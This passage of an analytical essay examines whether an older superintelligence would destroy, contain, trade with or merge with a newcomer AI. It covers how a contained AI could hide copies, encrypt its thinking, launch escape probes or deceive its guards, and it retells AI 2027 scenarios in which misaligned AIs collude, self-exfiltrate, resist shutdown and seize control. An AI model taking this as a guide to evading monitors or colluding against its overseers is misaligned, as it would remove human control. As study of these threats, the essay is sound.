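Greenblatt gives perhaps a 30% chance that an AI would care about human survival at a level above one thousandth. Even that much concern for a newcomer would not protect it if it had a 1% chance of overtaking the older party.

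An AI's concern for humans may also not extend to a newcomer. Christiano suggests that an AI might care about the civilisation that created it, and might learn kindness by imitating kind humans. An older AI on Earth would not have been created by the newcomer or learned kindness from it, although kindness learned from humans might extend to other minds. An alien civilisation would have no connection to human culture, so any concern for a newcomer would have to come from its own past.

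### Whether intelligence brings benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways an AI might become kind as it becomes more intelligent. It might find that treating humans well serves its other goals, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that these routes are insufficient or unlikely to work for a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately provide for them.

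Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports on a talk in which Fox explained the weakness of the first route. Benevolence that serves other goals depends on someone being able to monitor, reward and punish the powerful agent, and humans may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. A young newcomer is in the same position as the humans. It may later grow strong enough to reward or punish the older party, but the older party fears that growth.

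A lasting habit of cooperation is more plausible in an old civilisation than in an AI that pulled ahead of its rivals within months. The civilisation's members may have lived among equals for a long time, when cooperation was useful, and kept the habit afterwards. But a long history of war could also leave lasting habits, and a newcomer could not tell which kind of history a civilisation had from its age alone.

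### Knowledge, variety and trade

An older party that cared nothing for a newcomer might still find it useful. Chakrabarti (2025) makes this kind of case for humanity in an open letter to future AIs, a revision of a 2023 letter by James Miller and colleagues. An AI will learn much more, so it may later discover reasons to want humans around. If it had destroyed them, bringing them back would probably take a lot of resources, and the people it brought back would trust it less. Humans might also process information in ways that complement the AI's own, and they could teach it about other evolved species it may one day meet.

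These arguments are weaker for a newcomer on the same planet, because it is software and the older AI could shut it down and keep a copy. Suppose that storing the copy takes 1 unit, bringing the total for destroying and archiving the newcomer to 6 units. Leaving it alone would then be better only if a running newcomer was worth at least 94 units more than a stored one. It might be worth that much if the older AI wanted to see what the newcomer would become or discover, but the older AI could learn some of that by running the copy in isolation.

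People who expect trade to protect the weaker side often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. MIRI's essay illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Each country still gets what it wants, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

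Freedonia gains an hour by trading, compared with not trading. But the calculation leaves out what Freedonia could gain by taking Sylvania's land and workers. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans could sometimes gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them, because the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the labour of the people who lived on it.

In the example, trade therefore protects the newcomer only if it is worth more than 95 units to the older party. The older party could take the newcomer's 100 units and use them itself, so the newcomer would have to supply almost as much value as the older party could produce with them, and still have enough left to run on. It can do that only if it offers something the older party can't make or get elsewhere for fewer units.

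A reader of the sunlight essay objected that this shows only that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee peace, not that trade will fail, and that the victims might fight back. The objection is stronger for a newcomer that can defend itself. If destroying it took 60 units instead of 5, trade would need to be worth only 40 units.

Distance also helps the newcomer, because an older civilisation could receive the newcomer's discoveries by radio without travelling to its star. If the journey made the newcomer's 100 units worth only 10 to the older civilisation, knowledge worth more than 5 units would be enough reason to leave the newcomer alone.

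### Whether powerful agents avoid one another

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from evolution that conflict between powerful agents usually stops short of destruction. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, though the young would be easy prey. One explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help them find rodents, which are easier to catch. People and jellyfish can harm each other, but people usually swim away or dive elsewhere rather than try to wipe jellyfish out. Criminal gangs often fight but rarely destroy one another, because looking for a new market is usually easier.

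The essay also argues that destroying a rival gets harder as the work goes on, because the survivors adapt, hide and retaliate. An older party might therefore start a campaign against a newcomer and find it not worth finishing.

These examples are better evidence about agents that can keep apart than about two AIs on one planet. A swimmer can leave the water, and a civilisation can ignore a star 1,000 light years away, but two AIs that want the same power stations can't easily avoid each other. The examples are also biased towards peace, because they come from species and gangs that still exist, and pairs in which one side wiped out the other are harder to observe.

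A newcomer AI also differs from jellyfish because it could become more intelligent while others avoid it. Avoiding it could therefore give it time to become dangerous, and the growing burden of a long campaign may be a reason to strike early.

Even an older party that feels no kindness towards a newcomer can lose less by leaving it alone, if the newcomer uses very little. In the example, destroying the newcomer would use 5 units, so the older party would lose less by tolerating a harmless newcomer that took only 3. If the newcomer took more than 5, the older party would need to find it useful or like it to have a reason to leave it alone.

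Even then, the older party need not leave the newcomer entirely alone. It could give up 3.5 units to contain the newcomer, and still have the satisfaction of its survival and learn much of what it could teach. The older party would have reason to give up the full 100 units only if it valued the newcomer's freedom, or what the newcomer could do only if free, at more than 96.5 units.

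## The case for letting it live under limits

An older party that wants a newcomer to survive but fears what it may become can set a limit on its power. The newcomer may do as it likes below that limit, but the older party stops it if it tries to go further.

Under a limit, the older party never lets the newcomer become strong, so it doesn't have to rely on what the newcomer would do with that strength, as it would with a promise to stay weak. In the earlier bargaining model, if each side would lose 0.5% of everything at stake by fighting and monitoring took no effort, waiting would be better than attacking as long as the limit kept the newcomer's eventual chance of winning a war below about 1.1%. The limit must be tighter if the older party would lose less by attacking. If it would lose only 0.01%, the limit would have to keep that chance below about 0.6%.

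### How high the limit can be

The older party has to set the limit below the level at which the newcomer becomes dangerous, because the newcomer will keep growing while the older party notices a breach and responds. If the newcomer's power multiplies by g every year, and noticing and responding take d years in total, the highest safe limit is the dangerous level divided by g^d.

| Newcomer's growth | Time to notice and respond | Highest safe limit, as a share of the dangerous level |
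|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | One week | About 99% |
| Doubles every year | 10 years | About one thousandth |
| 1% a year | 2,000 years | About one 440-millionth |

The first row could describe two AIs on one planet, and the last a civilisation 1,000 light years from the newcomer. Even the limit in the last row might leave the newcomer room to live. If it became dangerous only when it used the whole output of a star like the Sun, it could safely use about five times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if it grew by 2% a year instead of 1%, the safe limit would fall to the output of about two large nuclear reactors. A distant civilisation that underestimated the growth rate by one percentage point could set the limit far too high.

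### What the older party would have to watch

Computing hardware largely determines how much thinking a newcomer can do and how many copies of itself it can run, but better software gets more work out of the same chips. If the newcomer doubled its software's efficiency every year, a fixed stock of chips would do about 1,000 times as much work after ten years. To offset this, the older party would have to keep lowering the hardware limit or control how the newcomer rewrites itself.

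Energy use is easier to observe, because computers turn the energy they use into heat. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) mentions excess infrared radiation as one sign that could reveal alien spacecraft hiding among the asteroids. An older party could look for a newcomer's machines in the same way. A cap on energy would restrict computing and industry, though it would not stop the newcomer from learning to do more with its allowance.

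Manufacturing affects how quickly a newcomer could break the other limits. A newcomer that buys its chips can grow only as fast as its suppliers will sell them. But if it has factories that build more factories, and their number doubles every month, one factory becomes 4,096 in a year. An inspector who visited annually would then face a much stronger opponent at each visit.

A newcomer could start again after an attack if a single copy of it survived. A stored copy uses no power until something runs it, so a cap on energy would not reveal it. On Earth, a newcomer could also hide copies on other people's computers, so the older AI would have to search far beyond the newcomer's own data centres.

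The newcomer could escape altogether by spacecraft. A probe carrying a copy of it and the tools to build a factory could start again around a star where nobody was watching. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probe would be a light year away after ten years, so the older party would do best to stop it at launch.

### An AI that prevents other AIs

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an enforcer of this kind to protect humans from their own technology. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. One of its goals would be to prevent the development of any technology, including a rival AI, that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own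 intelligence, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel wants the nanny to give humans time to prepare for the Singularity, the radical change he expects from AI much more intelligent than humans. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever. A newcomer would have more reason to obey the temporary nanny than the permanent one, since it might gain its freedom by waiting and might even become the successor.

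Goertzel considers the objection that the nanny might fail to recognise a technology more intelligent than itself. He replies that it would be supervising people much less intelligent than it is, like a person watching over a room of chimps. This is a good answer while humans are still building the newcomer, but a newcomer already running may be the nanny's equal. Because the nanny is designed not to improve itself quickly, a newcomer that grew unnoticed for long enough could overtake it.

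Goertzel also argues that Omohundro's drives towards resources and power apply to AIs that compete with others of similar strength, so the nanny would not have them. He makes an exception if somebody sneaks a powerful competitor past its defences, or if it meets alien minds. In either case the nanny would itself face a newcomer or an older party, and would have reasons to seek power, which its designers had hoped to avoid.

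According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon have suggested that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a Friendly AI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interests. An older superintelligence might have solved those problems for itself, but it would still have to solve them again for any guard it built and sent away.

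### Limits that leave room for variety

A singleton might enforce limits even on a newcomer that could never threaten it. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races, which waste resources even if nobody fights, and a race to colonise space in which competitors burned up resources they could have shared. A newcomer that joined such a race would do damage even if it had no chance of winning, so a singleton might restrict the newcomer's spacecraft more tightly than its computers.

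A singleton might also want newcomers to exist. If a state stagnates, other states can overtake it or give its people a model for reform, but a singleton that goes wrong has no outside competitors to correct it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might therefore maintain a variety of societies within itself. A newcomer under limits could be one of them, as long as the limits left it free enough to try something different.

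Bostrom also describes how agents could maintain order without a central guard. They could adopt a moral code that requires them to favour others that follow it. If enough agents did so and could check on one another, a newcomer would do better by joining than by staying outside. Members would still have to monitor the newcomer, but they could punish it by refusing to deal with it instead of attacking it.

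### Zoos and forbidden planets

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent aliens might be almost everywhere and have set humans aside in a kind of wilderness area or zoo. He predicted that humans will never find the aliens, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to prevent it (quoted in Universe Today). This makes the idea hard to test.

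A zoo of this kind protects its inhabitants from visitors, and it contains them only if the keepers also stop them from leaving. Baum and colleagues discuss several milestones at which hidden aliens might reveal themselves, including international unity and the discovery of light-speed travel. They also suggest that the aliens might be waiting to see whether humans become a sustainable society before gaining the ability to travel between stars. In that case, the aliens' response to human interstellar travel would depend on how humans had behaved beforehand.

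In Martyn Fogg's version of this idea, the interdict hypothesis, published in 1987, early civilisations spread through the galaxy long before humans existed and later agreed to leave inhabited planets alone.

Such an agreement works only if everyone keeps it. If 100 civilisations each had a 1% chance of breaking it, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. *Spatio-Temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis* (2011) describes a possible solution from Hair, who studied how long the galaxy's first civilisation might have existed before the second appeared. The first could have been there when the others began and guided them towards a common culture. This might explain how they came to share a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would be tolerant.

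It is also unclear how a zoo's keepers would treat a new AI built on the planet they were watching. They might protect it as much as its makers if they wanted to preserve whatever the planet produced, but if their aim was to preserve living species, they might see it as a danger to the inhabitants and remove it.

### A civilisation that restrains itself and its neighbours

The economist Robin Hanson gives a less kind reason for restraint. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he considers what would happen if our descendants came to value the rules and coordination that a world government made possible. Distant colonies would be hard to govern because they could not wait for central approval of every decision or take part as equals without slowing everything down. A single group of colonists that broke away and kept expanding could undo the government's success everywhere else, so the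 government might ban colonisation beyond a distance it could manage.

Hanson suggests that an older civilisation with such a ban would also want to stop its neighbours from expanding. It would gain little from restraining its own colonists if an AI from a nearby star could spread through the same region. So it might travel to places where new civilisations could arise and wait there to enforce the ban.

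A newcomer could live safely beside such a civilisation, however intelligent it became, as long as it stayed at home. But enforcing the ban would carry the same risk that the ban was meant to avoid, because guards living far from home, with enough equipment to stop a civilisation from expanding, might decide to expand themselves. The policy makes sense only if the older civilisation can control a few guards much better than it could control colonies.

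Hanson offers the idea as a possible explanation of UFO reports. That is a weak reason to believe it, because a guard that wanted its neighbours to obey a rule could tell them the rule.

Baum and colleagues describe a civilisation that values all civilisations equally and sees a species expanding so quickly that it may destroy many of them. The civilisation would prefer the species to change course and survive. If it doubted that this was possible, it might attack early, because the species would become harder to destroy as it expanded. Baum and colleagues think humans may just now be entering the period when others could detect their expansion, because greenhouse gases are changing the light that Earth sends into space.

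This civilisation has nothing to gain from the attack and may be in no danger itself. Whether it contains the newcomer or destroys it depends on whether it thinks the newcomer will accept a limit. An AI that grew as fast as it could would seem less likely to accept one than an AI that had stopped growing for a while, even if both were far below the dangerous level. Visible restraint may therefore protect a newcomer long before anyone tells it what the limit is.

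An article on the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams suggests that humans who found an emerging spacefaring species might rate the threat it posed as green, amber or red. It compares alien monitoring of humanity to the Allies' monitoring of German nuclear work in the Second World War. An older party could use such a scale to decide when to inspect a suspicious newcomer more often, before resorting to force. But the ratings depend largely on whether the newcomer's intentions appear benign, and intentions are much harder to judge from a distance than energy use.

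### Delay and the need for guards

Baum and colleagues point out that exchanging messages with a planet only 50 light years away would take 100 years. To enforce a limit on a fast-growing newcomer, a watcher 1,000 light years away, as in the earlier example, must station guards nearby before the newcomer appears.

In our solar system, such guards could hide among the asteroids. Light from Earth would reach them in well under an hour, so they could notice a new factory or launch almost at once. But a guard that asked its home civilisation what to do would wait 2,000 years for the answer. The guard would therefore need permission to act alone, the weapons to destroy a newcomer, and enough intelligence to understand one. To protect itself from a new AI, the older party would have to trust a powerful AI that it could not supervise.

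If the guard's abilities stayed fixed, a newcomer might eventually surpass it. If the guard could improve itself, it might keep up, but its goals might change over thousands of years.

The newcomer might also persuade the guard to let it go. It could claim that the guard's home civilisation had collapsed 500 years earlier. The guard could not check this, because its latest news from home would be 1,000 years old. Or the newcomer might capture a guard, copy its software and study the copy until it found a weakness. It could then send false reports home in the guard's name.

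Several guards could watch one another. If each of three guards had a 1% chance of being won over, and their failures were independent, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. If they were identical, the argument or software flaw that defeated one would probably defeat all three, so the chance would stay close to 1%. Using different designs would help, but the older party would then have to make sure each design was trustworthy.

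Even loyal guards could miss a probe. If they caught 99.9% of launches and the newcomer attempted 1,000, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63%. The guards could prevent this by punishing the newcomer severely after the first attempt, but only if they knew who had launched the probe.

How much this matters depends on what an escaped probe could do. In the earlier example, containment was better than destruction only if the remaining risk of being overtaken stayed below four in a million. If an escaped probe gave the newcomer a 1% chance of eventually overtaking the older party, containment would be better only if the chance of any probe ever escaping stayed below 0.04%.

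### Why limits lead to hiding and inspection

A newcomer that wants more than its allowance has a reason to grow in secret. Whether it tries depends on what it would gain, what it would lose, and how likely the older party is to catch it.

Suppose a new AI could live openly on 1 unit of resources or grow secretly to 100, but would lose everything if the older party caught it. If it valued every unit equally, it would obey only if the chance of being caught was at least 99%, because it would have so little to lose. With an allowance of 20 units, an 80% chance would be enough. So the older party could inspect less if it set a more generous limit.

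But an older party that only minimised its losses would not offer 20 units, since it would lose only 5 by destroying the newcomer. With monitoring still at 2 units and the remaining risk at 0.5, it would lose less through containment than destruction only if the allowance were below 2.5 units. It would then have to catch at least 97.5% of attempts to cheat. If inspection that thorough took more than 2 units, the older party would have to reduce the allowance further, which would make cheating more tempting.

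A newcomer with diminishing returns would be easier to contain. If it valued 100 units only twice as much as 1 unit, a 50% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. An older party might therefore accept a limited newcomer that was content with little and destroy an equally powerful one that always wanted more, if it could tell them apart.

How the older party punishes breaches also matters. If it only removed whatever exceeded the limit, the newcomer would lose nothing by trying and could try again. If it destroyed the newcomer for any breach, a newcomer caught in a minor one would have nothing more to lose by going further, fighting or fleeing. If it instead took away part of the newcomer's allowance after a small breach, the newcomer would still have something to lose.

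Bostrom expects better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, to make a singleton easier to create, but thinks wider use of cryptography could make one with strong central control harder to establish. Encryption could also limit inspection. An older party could count a newcomer's chips and measure its power use without being able to read its encrypted calculations. It might then ban encryption or demand access to everything the newcomer thought, which would restrict the newcomer far more than a cap on hardware.

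Inspection may also frighten a newcomer that doesn't want to break the rules, because an inspector that knows where every chip and copy is also knows what to destroy. The newcomer might hide one copy in case the older party changed its mind, and an inspector that found the copy could not easily tell whether it was insurance or preparation for an attack.

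## The case for absorbing it by trade or merger

Guards and inspections would matter less if the newcomer wanted the older party to succeed. The older party could bring this about by sharing whatever they would otherwise fight over, by trading with the newcomer, or by merging the two AIs. A newcomer that gains from the arrangement has less reason to hide than one that only faces a cap on its power.

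### Dividing what a fight would waste

Fearon's bargaining model, in which both sides gain by settling instead of fighting, still works when one side is almost certain to win. Suppose the two parties are competing for 100 units of resources. The older party would win a fight with probability 0.99 and lose 2 units in the process, so it can expect:

0.99 × 100 − 2 = 97

The newcomer would win with probability 0.01 and lose 0.5 units, so it can expect:

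0.01 × 100 − 0.5 = 0.5

If the two parties fight, together they can expect only 97.5 of the 100 units, because fighting wastes 2.5. If they settle and split those 2.5 units equally, each gets 1.25 more than it could expect from a fight. The older party ends up with 98.25 units and the newcomer with 1.75.

The model does not require the two parties to divide the saving equally. The older party could make a final offer of just over 0.5 units, and the newcomer would do better to accept than refuse. A newcomer that could hold out for more might get almost 3. The equal split comes from a rule by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies this rule to agents with different values, both when their power is equal and when it is split 80 to 20.

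A newcomer that dislikes risk would settle for less. If it values resources by their square root, 100 units are worth only ten times as much to it as one. Leaving aside its losses from fighting, a 1% chance of winning all 100 units is then worth the same to it as 0.01 units for certain, so the older party could avoid a fight by offering it a ten-thousandth of what is at stake.

All of this depends on a fight causing significant losses. The table shows what happens as victory brings smaller losses and becomes more certain. Each pair lists the older party's figure first.

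| Older party's chance of winning | Losses from fighting | Expected from a fight | Saving from peace | Shares if they split the saving equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 and 0.5 | 97 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 98.25 and 1.75 |
| 99% | 0.02 and 0.005 | 98.98 and 0.995 | 0.025 | 98.9925 and 1.0075 |
| 99.99% | 0.001 and 0.005 | 99.989 and 0.005 | 0.006 | 99.992 and 0.008 |

In the middle row, the newcomer still gets about one unit because it has a 1% chance of winning, but the older party now gains only 0.0125 units from the deal. In the last row the older party gains 0.003 units, so it would do better to attack if negotiating with the newcomer and checking its good faith took even 0.01 units. If the older party were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would have a reason to make peace only if the newcomer were worth something to it alive.

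### Trade or merger

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each has information the other lacks. A merger avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running an organisation follow their own interests instead of its owners'. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because they could merge by creating something like a third AI. A merged company still employs people with their own ambitions, whereas two AIs could in principle design a successor with only the goals they had agreed on.

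Trade can also make the newcomer more dangerous. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that a state may prefer no trade to a very lopsided one because power is relative and the other side can spend its gains on weapons. In the earlier example, the older party held 1,000,000 units, the newcomer held 100, and the older party would lose 500,000 if the newcomer overtook it. Suppose a trade gave the older party 10 units and the newcomer 5. The older party would gain more units, but it would become only 0.001% richer, while the newcomer would become 5% richer. If the trade raised the newcomer's chance of overtaking by more than one in 50,000, the older party's expected loss would exceed the 10 units it gained, and it should refuse the trade.

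A complete merger would remove this danger, because no separate newcomer would remain to overtake anyone. Whether the newcomer would count that as survival depends on its goals. An AI that cares only about producing thumbtacks loses nothing if a different AI produces them, but an AI that wants to go on existing might see little difference between merging and being destroyed.

### Combining two sets of goals

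*The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex, calls this kind of merger a *values handshake*, in which two agents adopt one combined set of goals. Alexander imagines that humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet, each has several reasons not to fight. It might lose, it would have to spend resources on weapons, and even if it won, it might be too weak to resist a third party. The losing side might do something terrible out of spite or desperation, such as destroying the universe. Fighting also has little point if both can predict who would win.

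If a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a conflict, they could divide the universe between them. If they trust each other, they can also rewrite themselves as a single AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merged AI can use each resource for whichever product it suits best and present a united front to any third party. The essay also extends this kind of merger to superintelligences that never meet, which requires further assumptions.

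The simplest way to combine the goals is to add them up with weights. If w is the weight on the older party's goals, the merged AI tries to maximise:

w × (score by the older party's goals) + (1 − w) × (score by the newcomer's goals)

A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI can both gain by merging. Suppose there are 60 units of iron, each of which makes 3 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and 40 units of brass, each of which makes 1 paperclip or 3 thumbtacks. If the AIs stay separate and divide each metal 60–40, the paperclip AI gets 36 units of iron and 24 of brass, enough for 132 paperclips. The thumbtack AI gets the rest, enough for 72 thumbtacks. A merged AI that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks a weight of 0.4 would use all the iron for paperclips and all the brass for thumbtacks, making 180 paperclips and 120 thumbtacks. The separate AIs could reach the same result by swapping iron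 for brass, but they would have to negotiate and check every swap.

The same formula can leave a weak newcomer with nothing. If every unit of metal made either one paperclip or one thumbtack, each paperclip would add 0.6 to the merged AI's total and each thumbtack only 0.4, so the AI would make only paperclips. If the newcomer's weight were 0.01 and the older party's 0.99, the merged AI would spend a resource on the newcomer's goals only if the resource served them more than 99 times as well as it served the older party's.

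The newcomer could avoid this by asking for a guaranteed share, or for a formula with diminishing returns. For example, if the merged AI devoted x of its 100 units to the older party's goals and maximised 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln(100 − x), it would choose x = 99 and leave one unit for the newcomer's goals.

The weights also mean nothing until the parties agree on a common scale. If the newcomer counted its thumbtacks in thousands instead of one by one, the same 1% weight would give it a thousandth of the influence. People at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute once looked for a single way to settle negotiations or merge competing moral theories. According to *Gains from trade*, a forum post about a slug bargaining with a galaxy, a weighted sum seemed clearly the right approach, but every way of choosing the weights had problems.

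Both parties gain most when their goals aren't directly opposed. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, sharing control of the future with people who care about animal welfare. An agent that cared about both goals might keep the forests and treat the animals' diseases, which would please the animal welfare side a great deal while the ecologists gave up little. An older AI that wanted energy and a newcomer that wanted to keep a detailed record of Earth's history could accommodate each other just as easily. But if the newcomer wanted as many paperclips as possible and the older party wanted none, any gain for one would be a loss for the other, and they could share only what they saved by not fighting.

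*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than humans do, for example by combining their *utility functions*, the rules by which they score outcomes. Like people, AIs might not have an explicit rule of this kind, but they could still negotiate a compromise and build a successor to carry it out. Some designs would still be hard to combine. For example, an AI that lets humans correct it or switch it off could not merge with one that refuses, unless one of them gave way.

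### Two scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published two detailed stories in which AIs make bargains like these. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues its work despite signs that its AI, Agent-4, has goals of its own. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

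By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any human in every field. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, was only mildly superhuman at the start of that year. It is also misaligned, and it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do given the chance. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing, and both countries put AI in charge of more and more of their armed forces.

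In 2029 the two governments make peace on terms that the AIs proposed. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 together design a new AI, Consensus-1, to replace them both, and everyone expects it to want both countries to flourish. The two countries install it on their chips under international monitoring. Consensus-1 actually inherits the misaligned goals of both older AIs. It now has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The Chinese AI's goals have some place in the world that follows, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't go into the details.

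The "slowdown" ending of AI 2027 has a different bargain. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds Safer-4, which, unlike Agent-4, serves its American masters. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4's side is stronger, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will even let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources. This version of Consensus-1 mainly enforces the two AIs' treaty instead of blending their goals.

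The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two assumptions, so that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may soon discover its real goals. If it escaped by itself, it would have little hardware, no alibi and no powerful allies. Instead, it quietly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. DeepCent gives the copy to its own AI, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 effectively runs DeepCent and has the company's hardware, but Agent-4 is more capable.

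Deep-1 is misaligned as well. It secretly runs a few copies of Agent-4, talks to them and decides to cooperate. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs form a single interdependent group that works throughout DeepCent's systems, an arrangement the scenario compares to a corporate merger. Agent-4 gains hardware and an ally, and Deep-1 becomes vastly more intelligent thanks to Agent-4's ideas.

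The American government then tests Agent-4, concludes that it is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. DeepCent's managers worry that it might sabotage them too, so they freeze their copies. They can do without Agent-4 because Deep-1, which they have renamed Deep-2, is now nearly as capable. But Agent-4 has already sent copies of itself to data centres around the world, and in November 2027 it publishes itself online. More than a dozen countries start using it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of a large arsenal, but they still estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. Meanwhile, the United States is concentrating its hardware on Elara-3, an AI from another American company that appears trustworthy.

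In December, an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre brings the world close to war. The United States retaliates but doesn't escalate, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 offer Elara-3 a deal that lets it do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 will get 50% of the resources in space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more hardware and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much more powerful than any of the countries that host Agent-4.

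The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and their secret division of space. At first, countries have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI hardware, while factories produce new chips that can run only Consensus-1. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. The deal holds, and in later decades Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for the stars and a world government led by the United States replaces China's regime. Humanity settles other galaxies but has permanently lost three-quarters of space.

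Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75% of space even though they would probably lose a war, so strength alone doesn't explain the split. If they had a 10% chance of winning and Elara-3's side would win otherwise, Elara-3's side could expect an average of 90% of space from a war, before counting its losses. It should accept 25% only if it considers the damage from the war at least as bad as losing 65% of space. In the story, Elara-3 wants to prevent mass death, would rather have a small share than risk losing everything, and gets to keep Earth. An older AI with no vulnerable population to protect would have much less reason to concede so much.

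Both scenarios show how such a bargain might come about, but they aren't evidence that it would, since nobody has seen superhuman AIs make one. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of *AI 2027* guesswork. The later scenario's author took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the similar endings aren't independent. He also thought the treaty might well collapse into a world war, and chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model.

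The stronger party doesn't have every advantage in either story. DeepCent-2 has the Chinese military behind it, and Agent-4 is more capable than the AI that takes it in. A newcomer weaker in hardware, industry and intelligence would find it harder to get such terms.

### Objections to a merger between unequals

In the forum reply *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen argues that the deal between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 is implausible because Agent-5 is so much more powerful. Gatlen accepts that DeepCent-2 might still be worth bargaining with, since it could persuade China to threaten or bomb American data centres, or convince the world to shut down both AIs. Gatlen guesses there is a 70% chance that this would be enough to make Agent-5 prefer a contract to conflict, if negotiating the contract had no drawbacks. The main doubts are about carrying out the deal.

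If the two AIs design a successor together, the weaker one may not understand the design well enough to spot a trick. Gatlen compares this to the "lemons" problem in economics, in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay the full price of a good one. DeepCent-2 would want a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps larger than Agent-5 would give. In the bargaining example, the newcomer could expect 0.5 units from a fight, and the older party would concede at most 3. If the newcomer thought there was less than a one-in-six chance that the successor would honour its share, even an offer of 3 units would be worth less to it than fighting, and the two could not reach a deal.

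Gatlen also doubts that an AI's values can be moved from one system to another. A modern AI is a large network of numbers with no separate file of values to copy, and its values may be mixed in with everything else it has learned. Gatlen gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. By then, humans might have become suspicious or built something more capable.

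*AI 2027* partly answers the problem of transferring values. If AIs learn how to give a superintelligence any goals they choose, they can also build one that obeys a treaty. This enforcer needn't share either side's values, because an instruction to give each side certain stars is far simpler than a full account of what that side would do with them. The difficulty of transferring values is therefore a serious problem for the race ending, where Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both AIs, but a much smaller one where Consensus-1 only enforces a division of space. The weaker AI would still have to make sure that the enforcer contained no hidden tricks.

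Gatlen suggests that, rather than merge, the AIs might prefer a lottery to decide which of them survives. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. They could agree to a draw with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent-2 and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5. Each would then be twice as likely to end up in control as in a fight, and neither would have to combine its goals with the other's. Gatlen admits it is unclear how they could make sure the loser was really deleted without a stronger third party to run the draw.

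A lottery would also mean the older party need not fear the newcomer's later growth, because only one of them would be left. But it would suit few older parties. In the bargaining example, a lottery with a 1.75% chance of taking everything would give the newcomer the same average payoff as the 1.75-unit deal. An older party with diminishing returns would much rather give up 1.75 units than run a 1.75% risk of deletion. The newcomer would also have to accept a 98.25% chance of deletion instead of a small but certain share.

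### What a weak newcomer could offer

Agent-4 gains its place at DeepCent by offering ideas, but these protect it only briefly. Once Deep-1 has learned enough from Agent-4, DeepCent can freeze Agent-4's copies without losing much. Ideas are also hard to trade, since the newcomer may have to reveal an idea to prove that it is valuable.

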